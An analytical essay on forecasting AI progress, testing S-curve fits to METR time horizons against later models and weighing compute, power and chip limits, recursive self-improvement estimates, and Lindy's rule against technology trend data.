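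The curve may not pass exactly through GPT-5's measurement. Its mean squared error over 15 models is 27.37, so the squared errors total about 411, and no single error can exceed √411, or about 20 minutes. Even if the curve is too high at GPT-5 by that much, its ceiling is at most 5.2 hours.

Comparing this ceiling with later models requires an adjustment, because METR's expanded task set raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes, a factor of 1.56. Raising the ceiling by the same factor gives 8.2 hours. This favours the S-curve, because METR found a modelling problem in March 2026 and lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*).

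For comparison, the table includes METR's 207-day doubling time, extended for ten months from o3's 110 minutes.

| | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ceiling consistent with the S-curve | 5.2 hours | 8.2 hours |
| METR's exponential in February 2026 | about 5 hours | about 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), measured | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026), measured | – | at least 16 hours |

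The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from its developer, Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The figure for Mythos Preview comes from METR, which regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The test doesn't depend on Mythos, because Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper and would exceed the highest estimate of the ceiling even at 9.6 hours, 20% below the reported 12.

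The S-curve's inflection date, June 2025, also appears too early, and checking it requires no estimate of the ceiling. On METR's expanded tasks, the frontier rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 214 minutes with GPT-5 in August, a gain of about 28 minutes a month. Over the next six months, from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the gain was about 84 minutes a month, or 60 if the reading for Opus 4.6 is 20% too high. Absolute growth was therefore still increasing well after the date when the S-curve was supposed to be steepest.

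Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the forecast first in a list of premature predictions that a trend would level off. That is a little harsh, since Ge and colleagues offered the curve as a plausible alternative and said continued exponential growth was plausible too. But their abstract also said that the inflection point had already passed, which the later readings contradict.

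The readings refute this ceiling and this inflection date. Growth could still have a ceiling, because refitting the S-curve to the new data can give a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. The readings don't confirm METR's original line either. Its seven-month doubling time also gave too low a forecast for February 2026, slightly below even the S-curve's highest possible ceiling. Its only advantage over the S-curve was that its forecast kept rising.

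The model that multiplies base capability by reasoning has not yet been properly tested, because METR's original series ended in May with Mythos Preview, before the model's projection separates from METR's exponential. The two stay close until about 3 July 2026, so both are too low for February. After July, both factors in the model are past their inflection points, and each has less than one doubling left. The model therefore predicts less than a fourfold rise from there, whereas a quantity that doubles every 207 days rises fourfold in under 14 months. If METR's newer and longer tasks can measure horizons reliably over that range, the difference should be easy to see by the end of 2027.

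Forecasters can also test a curve without waiting for new data, by fitting it to models released before a cut-off date and comparing its predictions with later models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, describes a test of this kind that fits a line to the logarithms of models' horizons. The paper warns that a good result would not validate the line's future path. The test also leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, which avoids unreliable readings but removes the highest points from the series and could therefore make growth look slower than it was.

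### Waves of AI systems

An older S-curve forecast, *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025), adds technologies together instead of multiplying them. It fits a sum of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The curves are centred on 1957, 1993 and 2024, and contribute about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. In a sum like this, total growth stays close to exponential only if each curve is much larger than all the earlier ones. In the product that Ge and colleagues use, a new technology only has to multiply what is already there.

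The sum of curves has an R² of 0.9996, compared with 0.985 for a single logistic curve and 0.945 for an exponential. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI is developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives. They also say their results strongly refute the view that AI will continue to grow exponentially.

The fit can't support such a strong conclusion. The formula, a sum of logistic curves, has ten adjustable parameters, and another flexible formula, the log-periodic power law, fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.9995. The two practically tied on the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters, at 168.6 and 168.9, although the sum of logistic curves had a much smaller average percentage error (3% against 15%). Researchers in finance use the log-periodic power law to describe speculative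 bubbles. In its usual form, growth accelerates until a critical date, so the two formulas can imply very different futures even though they describe the past about equally well.

The series also does not measure capability. It is a running total that counts weak and strong systems equally, so it levels off only if people stop producing notable systems. AI could become much more capable while the number of new systems per year fell.

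The midpoint of the third wave is again close to the end of the data, a few months after the last reading. Jin and colleagues expect the total in 2040 to be about twice the total in 2023. Early S-curve fits also tend to put the ceiling at about twice the latest value.

They describe a further set of experiments as cross-validation, which in statistics normally means fitting a model to part of the data and predicting the rest. Here they instead fitted new logistic curves to other series. The curve for the number of AI papers on a preprint server also had its midpoint near the end of 2024. The midpoints for individual research fields ranged from late 2018 for data structures and algorithms to late 2026 for human-computer interaction. Both the original and new fits use data that end in 2023, so agreement between them doesn't test their forecasts for later years. To test the original forecast,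 they could have fitted their curve to the systems known by 2015 and compared its predictions with the next eight years of data.

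## Inferring a limit from what drives the growth

Forecasters who can't estimate a ceiling from early data can sometimes infer it from whatever will stop the growth, as Armstrong suggests in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*. For example, they know that a disease can't infect more people than there are, even if they don't know the exact form of the dampening term.

### Epidemics and the airspeed record

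The total population is a crude bound on an epidemic. Epidemiologists improve on it with the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune yet. Suppose that people mix at random and that a share x of them have caught the disease and become immune. Each new case then infects R₀(1 − x) others. New infections stop growing when this equals 1, which happens at

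x = 1 − 1/R₀

If R₀ is 3, the turning point comes when two thirds of the population have been infected. The final total is higher because people infected at that point still pass the disease on, though to fewer and fewer others. In the standard model, the final share infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R₀z), which gives 94%.

A forecaster can estimate R₀ from the first weeks of an outbreak, long before growth slows. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that people mix randomly, and R₀ falls when people change their behaviour, as they did in Spain. Armstrong suggests refining the estimate by studying similar diseases and the network of contacts. To estimate the timing, he would draw a pure exponential up to the inferred ceiling and then guess how much later the real turning point will come.

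Forecasting the airspeed record requires more knowledge of the causes. Astral Codex Ten describes the record as three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it neared a physical limit (a propeller, for example, loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound), and the record then rose only when another type of engine replaced it. The last type reached about 3,500 km/h, and no country wanted to pay for a successor. An engineer could have calculated the limit of each engine, but predicting the plateau also required predicting what governments would fund. The plateau also depended on the metric, because this record covers only air-breathing engines, and the rocket-powered X-15 flew about twice as fast in 1967.

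Nobody has found a physical limit for language models like those that keep a tall tower or a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon, a comparison Carlini (2025) makes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. The limits people have proposed are closer to assumptions, and models have already partly crossed several of them, such as the supposed inability to reason beyond a fixed number of steps. Carlini still expects something to stop exponential growth but says he has no idea what. Forecasters therefore tend to look for limits on the inputs to AI.

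### How long the inputs can keep growing

The broadest survey is *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It concludes that compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a system), investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing exponentially until 2030. Compute is central to the argument because Epoch regards it as the main driver of progress.

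Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much as the largest of 2025. But according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, about a third of the growth since 2020 came from longer training runs, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to roughly threefold a year, unless developers built larger clusters of chips faster or spread training across several clusters.

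In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Edelman and Ho argue that construction times will slow growth in a company's total stock of compute. Larger projects run into slower constraints:

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
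| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

They estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's length. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer projects mean slower growth. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030. Faster construction would relax the limit. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years.

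Electricity may become a constraint before chips or money. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025) reports Epoch's projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* (2025) gives 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training runs in 2030. Developers could relax this limit by dividing a run between sites. In 2024, as The Decoder reported, Epoch estimated that a local power supply could support runs of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, while sites spread over a wide area could support 2 to 45 gigawatts. Growth showed little sign of slowing by June 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

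The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and *AI in 2030* projects 2.3-fold annual growth in installed capacity. Training compute can grow faster than supply for a while because the largest training runs used only about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. If run lengths stayed the same, a single run would need every AI chip in the world between 2030 and 2032, so training compute has to slow down before then. New factories would postpone that date, and so would more capacity for chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, two bottlenecks in Epoch's 2024 study.

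Epoch's researchers expect existing public text and other media to support at least a few more years of scaling. *Slowdown After 2028* is less optimistic because many current models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). It estimates that a sparse model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, a plausible budget for 2026, would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before filtering. Developers can repeat text up to about five times with little loss. Since the ideal amount of data grows with the square root of compute, fivefold repetition allows 25 times as much compute, or about two years of growth at the usual rate. Beyond that, developers would need synthetic data, which they already use to train models to reason.

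Spending on compute can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would raise it from about $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion, roughly 8% of the current output of the United States. Revenue could support part of the increase. *AI in 2030* estimates that AI companies' revenue is growing threefold a year, enough to exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Carlini cites NASA as a warning, because its share of the federal budget rose fortyfold in its first seven years and then halved within five. But moon landings brought in no money, so NASA depended on political support in a way that a profitable AI company would not.

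### From slower inputs to slower progress

In an epidemic, the limit and the forecast are both numbers of people. The limits on AI are in dollars, gigawatts and chips, so a forecaster also needs a model of how capability depends on them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use

Y = F(A·C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. F is a function inferred from past data. The positive constant λ sets how much experiments help, and a larger β means progress becomes harder as algorithms improve.

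In this model, the percentage growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, which implies that F is a power law. If C and E grow together, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons.

The researchers applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for reaching a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay is longer, at seven years, because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown.

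These equations don't produce a ceiling. Even if compute stopped growing, A would continue to rise in proportion to t^(1/β), though by a smaller percentage each year. An input limit therefore gives a date after which growth slows, but not the level at which capability would stop.

The evidence for the power law is limited. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and tests. The larger models fell somewhat below the line, though correcting for inefficient use of data removed part of the shortfall. The equations also assume that compute is the only bottleneck in research, which rules out any acceleration from AI systems doing the research.

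### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Epoch's researchers turn compute forecasts into capability forecasts by extrapolating the trend in scores on tests where AI is already improving. They accept that this can't predict when general intelligence will arrive, because the tests may omit the hardest tasks that people do and some scores have barely begun to rise.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, considers trend extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks where AI already has some minimal competence. Where it has none, there is no trend to extend, so he prefers to reason from the difficulty of the task. To show what extrapolation misses, he reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table omits programming, mathematics and image generation, all of which were prominent by 2025.

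Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do these tasks. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Developers already have that much compute, so he concludes that they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He reasons that the brain's algorithm must be fairly compact, since its description fits in the genome.

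Evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to produce that algorithm, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. When he wrote, AI developers had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Suppose they start from 10³⁰, and the amount they need is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 tenfold steps up to 10⁴⁵. If their total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, they cover three of those steps, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more compute.

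The 20% figure depends heavily on the range. The upper end is the most that evolution could have used, and evolution may have needed far less. With an upper end of 10³⁶, the same calculation gives 50%. Spreading the probability evenly over the steps is also an assumption made for convenience. The assumed 1,000-fold growth in compute is itself an extrapolated trend, so the limits on inputs still apply to this method.

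His comparison of the two methods is selective too. He lists several trend forecasts that failed, but no failures among forecasts based on task difficulty. His main example of such a forecast is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, a date that has not yet arrived. Still, his objection to extrapolation holds for any ability with scores close to zero, since flat scores give little indication of when they will rise.

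### The case for slower progress

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that additional compute yields smaller and smaller gains from reinforcement learning (RL), the training behind reasoning models. In RL, a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Using OpenAI's published charts, Ord estimated that raising a model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20% to 80% by letting it reason for longer required about 100 times as much compute per answer. Getting the same gain from RL required about 10,000 times as much training compute.

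Scaling up RL still took little extra compute at first because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL between OpenAI's o1 and o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of the base model. Once RL uses as much compute as the base model, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had matched its base model's in July 2025.

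Ord's data are thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its best-known chart and the scores come from a few models made by one company. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, though benchmarks may exaggerate how good the cheaper models are. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* adds that even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, better algorithms and hardware would still provide the equivalent of ten times more compute every 1.6 years.

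In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (2026), Ord expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so rapid progress during 2026 is only weak evidence against this forecast.

### Feedback from AI-run research

Progress could instead speed up if AI systems improve their successors. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this with a reproduction number similar to R₀, which measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. It can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast while it is below 1, so a capability chart alone may not show whether the number is above 1.

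In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the strength of this feedback. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

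The researchers trace the effect of a small improvement around the loop. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise the index by about 0.065 points. If a full point raises research productivity by 15%, then 0.065 points raise it by about 1%. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient. At 15% per point, each improvement therefore leads to another of the same size, and a larger productivity gain per point makes the acceleration self-sustaining.

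The researchers estimate that each index point actually raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude models made them four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. Claude gained 16 index points over that period, and ln(4)/16 is about 0.09. At that rate, a 1% improvement produces only about another 0.6%. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold productivity gain, and the researchers think even fourfold is probably too high.

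Their conclusion, that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, is sensitive to the inputs. The 9% is an average since February 2025, and they believe the current figure is higher. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, that estimate lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7%, and 9% would then be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than that, which would raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

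An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each using half the compute, and AI research improves only one of them. Even if that step needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, to reflect the common observation that agents have mostly picked the low-hanging fruit of research.

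A shortage of compute could also stop the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only up to a ceiling that rises with training compute. Local opposition is already limiting data center construction, and by their account it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, argues by contrast that there is a good chance AI-run research could accelerate without additional hardware.

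### Whether a new method arrives in time

Cost and supply figures can show roughly when a method will become too expensive to scale, but not when researchers will find another. Ord says of his own forecast that nobody knows whether new ideas for scaling will appear. The product of S-curves that Ge and colleagues studied keeps growing only while new technologies keep arriving.

Reasoning models show how hard it is to predict when transitions will happen. According to Epoch's researchers, many people predicted that models would need a better way to use compute while answering, and RL training provided one once models were large enough. Yet Carlini recalls that, only months before the effects of this training became clear, people were saying that language models had levelled off at GPT-4. Language models have also gone through too few such transitions to estimate reliably how often they happen.

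Knowing what the next method will be isn't enough to predict when it will arrive, either. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet engine in 1930, while propeller aircraft were still setting speed records, but the first turbojet aircraft didn't fly until 1939.

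## How long an unexplained trend can be expected to last

A forecaster who can't tell from the data or the causes when growth will slow still knows how long it has lasted. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that this is enough for a rough forecast.

Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but he denies that anyone can infer from this when it will happen. Forecasters have often expected a trend to level off soon after they looked at it, but growth continued. The best way to avoid this mistake is to understand the process behind the trend, and people only partly understand AI. They know what data centers cost, but not why larger models keep improving so regularly, or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. For anyone who distrusts the detailed models of AI progress, Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's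 rule, which assumes that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

He concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who are sure AI will stop short of some level. They should either model what drives AI and explain where other models go wrong, or explain why they expect the trend to end sooner than Lindy's rule implies.

### The 22% figure

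Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%. The figure comes from a simple formula. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

t / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, the probability is 7/9, or 78%, so the trend has a 22% chance of ending sooner. When s equals t, the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the trend's age so far.

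The mean remaining life is infinite. If only the next S years are counted, the mean for a trend that has lasted t years is t·ln(1 + S/t), which grows slowly but without limit as S increases. For a seven-year trend, it is 19 years if the count stops after a century and 35 if it stops after a millennium. The mean is useless for a forecast because it depends mostly on remote possibilities.

Alexander says the rule holds "on average", as did the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot when he named it in 1982. But *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that the rule can't hold for both the mean and the median. If the mean remaining life always equals the age, the chance of lasting s more years is the square of the chance given by the formula above. A seven-year trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is slightly less than three years.

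### Gott's argument

The formula goes back to a 1993 paper by Gott in *Nature*. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* assumes that an observer comes across something at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If it has lasted t years so far, it will last at least s more only if that share is no more than t/(t + s), and the probability of this is t/(t + s).

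Gott first used the argument on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. There was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for another third of its age to three times its age, or about 2.7 to 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years after his visit.

Alexander appeals to the same intuition with two geysers. A stranger who reads on a sign that the first geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago would not expect an eruption within the hour. If the second geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely, and the chance under the formula is 86%.

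Gott also tested the rule on larger groups. His 95% range for how much longer something will last runs from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. On the day his paper appeared, 44 plays were running in New York. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within the range. For the 313 world leaders then in power, Gott reports a success rate of 94.55% in *Space Longevity*, with one case undecided.

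These results are less impressive than they look. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) points out that about 95% of any large group will be in the middle 95% of their lives if nobody selected them by age. This is true of plays, leaders and dogs, but it doesn't help predict how much longer one member will last once its age is known.

In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott could have expected to win $3,000 in total. Gott declined, replying that the rule applied only to a dog drawn at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, before any of them reached twice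 its age.

Caves argues that once the age is known, a forecast depends on what the forecaster already believed about typical lifespans. Gott's rule is reasonable only for someone who can't identify any relevant time scale. Ord similarly finds that for any group, the rule's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, but that individual estimates can be far off.

Ord also derives the rule without assuming a random moment of observation. This derivation assumes that a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but that this chance is unknown and every value up to some maximum is equally plausible. (Pierre-Simon Laplace used this reasoning in 1814 for draws from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls.) Trends with a high yearly risk mostly end early, so the forecaster's estimate of the risk falls with each year the trend survives, even though the risk itself stays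 the same. Averaging over the possible risks gives a result that approaches t/(t + s) as the record lengthens.

The yearly risk that a trend ends may also rise with the trend's age. If it rises in proportion to age, Ord's formulas give the squared version of the rule, and Alexander's 22% becomes 40%. If it rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in later life, a long past no longer implies a long future. AI may partly fit that pattern, because training compute grows by a constant percentage while some of the supplies it needs grow more slowly.

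### When the clock starts

Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting date. If the trend instead started in 2024, when METR's time horizons began to grow faster, it is two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within two more. Starting in 2010, when the current growth in training compute began, lowers that chance to 11%. Alexander's wording favours 2024, because he applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape.

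But these figures refer to different events. The trend of horizons doubling every four months could end without a plateau, either because the doubling time returns to seven months or because growth speeds up again. A 50% chance that the pace changes therefore implies a smaller chance that growth stops.

Another objection is that people may not notice a trend until it has lasted for years, in which case the moment of observation isn't random. Suppose that nobody would have looked at AI progress during the first three years of the trend. Gott's argument then applies only to the four years since, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 33%. The correction would be much larger for a fad that most people hear about near its peak.

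Laplace's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it already accounts for the trend's survival so far. If attention depends only on how far the trend has risen, it adds no further information about what comes next. Attention would matter if it helped to end the trend, as it can in a speculative bubble that runs out of new buyers.

Known inputs are a bigger problem for the rule, because they supply time scales and Caves requires that there be none. For example, Epoch expects a shortage of chips to slow the growth of training compute by about 2032. Lindy's rule gives a seven-year trend a 26% chance of lasting another 20 years, which is too high for the present growth rate of training compute if Epoch is right. Epoch's estimate should barely change the forecast for the next two years, though. Knowing the inputs mainly removes the long tail of the distribution, which is also what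 makes the mean infinite.

Alexander replies that he offers the rule only to people who reject such estimates, and that the estimates allow a few more years of growth. Critics who cite a shortage of chips or power are no longer treating AI as a mystery, so it is fair to ask them when the shortage will take effect and how much it will slow progress.

### Plateaus that forecasters called too early

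Alexander gives three examples of forecasts in which a trend flattens too soon: the S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons, which newer models quickly exceeded; the International Energy Agency's projections of solar power; and the United Nations' projections of birth rates.

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the solar projections in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* with what happened. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), he found that every edition since 2002 had assumed the sector would hardly grow or would even shrink. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how, in Hoekstra's chart, each edition kept annual installations near the latest figure, and the next edition did the same from a higher starting point. When annual installations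 are constant, total capacity grows at a steady rate instead of accelerating, so each edition in effect placed the inflection point in the present.

The 2018 edition went further, with a main scenario in which annual solar installations would fall until 2035, to 90 gigawatts (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The agency also had to correct shorter forecasts, and raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% within six months (Evans, *‘Exceptional new normal’*, 2021).

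The agency's main scenario was meant to show where announced policies would lead, not to be a best guess. But pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the agency's most progressive scenarios for solar were far too low. It also reports that the underlying study, which covered every edition of the Outlook from 1993 to 2022, found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so the agency's poor record on solar is not typical of all its work.

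Extending the exponential didn't work well for solar either. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and calculated that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that continued. On that path it would have supplied about 8% of the world's energy in 2024. It supplied roughly 3%, based on its share of about 7% of the world's electricity and the assumption that electricity accounts for 40% of all energy. Growth had slowed considerably without coming close to a plateau.

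The evidence on birth rates is more mixed. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares UN projections since 2010 with outcomes in the six countries where fertility fell by the largest percentage between 2010 and 2019, plus a few others. The projections match the outcomes badly, but this is partly because countries selected for unusually large falls in fertility will mostly have forecasts that were too high.

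Vistesen reports in *Falling global fertility, how far and how fast?* that global fertility fell from 2.57 to 2.25 children per woman in the decade to 2023. The UN expected the decline to slow and fertility to stay above replacement level, about 2.1, until 2050. If the decade's trend continued, fertility would fall below that level by 2027. Both dates are in the future, so the UN's projection can't yet count as another failed forecast.

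The UN has done better on total population. Our World in Data finds that most of the UN's past projections, including some from the 1960s, were close to later estimates. The errors have gone in both directions. The projections of world population in 2000 examined in the National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) were all too high, but The Overpopulation Project's *World population is growing faster than we thought* finds that most UN revisions between 2010 and 2022 raised the estimate of recent growth. However, total population is easy to forecast because most people alive today will still be alive in 30 years, so a forecaster can get it nearly right even with the wrong birth rates.

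Alexander chose his examples for a "Hall of Fame" of mistakes, so they can't show how often people who predict a plateau are wrong. It is also easy to list trends that stopped, such as the airspeed record. Farmer and Lafond mention that the cost of building coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980, and that a forecast of nuclear power based on its growth up to 1980 would have been far too optimistic. Estimating how reliable trends are requires a set of cases that nobody picked to show that trends last or that they stop.

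### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond come closest to providing one. They collected data on the costs of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and acrylic fibre, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks in this model are permanent, so an unusually good year lowers the expected cost in every later year. Fitting a straight line, as METR did, instead treats a good year as a temporary departure from the line.

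To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest value and add τ times the estimated drift, which is the total change over the past m years divided by m. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks accumulate, and they add τσ² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also uncertain. Its variance is σ²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies that variance by τ². The variance of the forecast error is therefore

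σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With five years of data, this is 10σ² for a forecast five years ahead and 100σ² for one 20 years ahead. With 20 years of data, the 20-year figure falls to 40σ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, so uncertainty about the speed of the trend becomes the larger source of error when the forecast period is longer than the record. Lindy's rule concerns a separate question, whether the trend will last, but in both cases a longer record supports a longer forecast.

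Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from past years, using only the previous six years of costs to predict up to 20 years ahead. Doing this for every possible year gave 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which the simple model does not account for. Adding a parameter for this brought the predicted errors into line at almost every τ. However, the researchers chose the parameter's value, 0.63, to produce that match, while the average estimated from individual technologies was only 0.25. The match in the overall size of the errors is therefore not independent evidence for the model, although their growth with τ does support it.

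The researchers found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, as expected if some trends were flattening, but few of the series were long enough to support a firm conclusion. Forecasts also improved as the researchers used more past data, up to the 16 years they tested. If the rates of decline had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse.

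The selection of technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data probably makes trends look more durable than they are. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies after looking at their full histories, so a technology that improved and then got worse was likely to be left out. Many of the chemical series came from a 1972 book, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis could disrupt them.

Applying these results to AI is also a large extrapolation. The study covers costs, and Farmer and Lafond expect production to depart from exponential growth more often than costs do. The fastest-improving technology in the study was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a little over half each year. AI time horizons are growing faster, at least threefold a year, and Farmer and Lafond found that faster trends tend to be noisier.

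A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also tested whether knowing an input improves forecasts. It compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product the world had made so far. The production figures improved the forecasts only slightly, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. This is modest evidence for simple trend extrapolation. But production often grows exponentially too, and in that case production figures add little information beyond the date. Knowing an input should help more when its growth is about to change, as some forecasters expect for AI compute.

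### Combining the pace with the chance of stopping

A forecaster can use Lindy's rule to adjust an ordinary trend forecast for the chance that the trend stops. Suppose the current time horizon is 16 hours and the success threshold is six doublings higher, at 1,024 hours, or about six months of human work. At four months per doubling, the trend has to continue for two more years to reach it. The table gives the chance that the trend lasts long enough to reach each of four thresholds, including this one.

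| Doublings needed | Time at four months each | Chance with a seven-year record | Chance with a two-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | 88% | 67% |
| 6 | 2 years | 78% | 50% |
| 9 | 3 years | 70% | 40% |
| 12 | 4 years | 64% | 33% |

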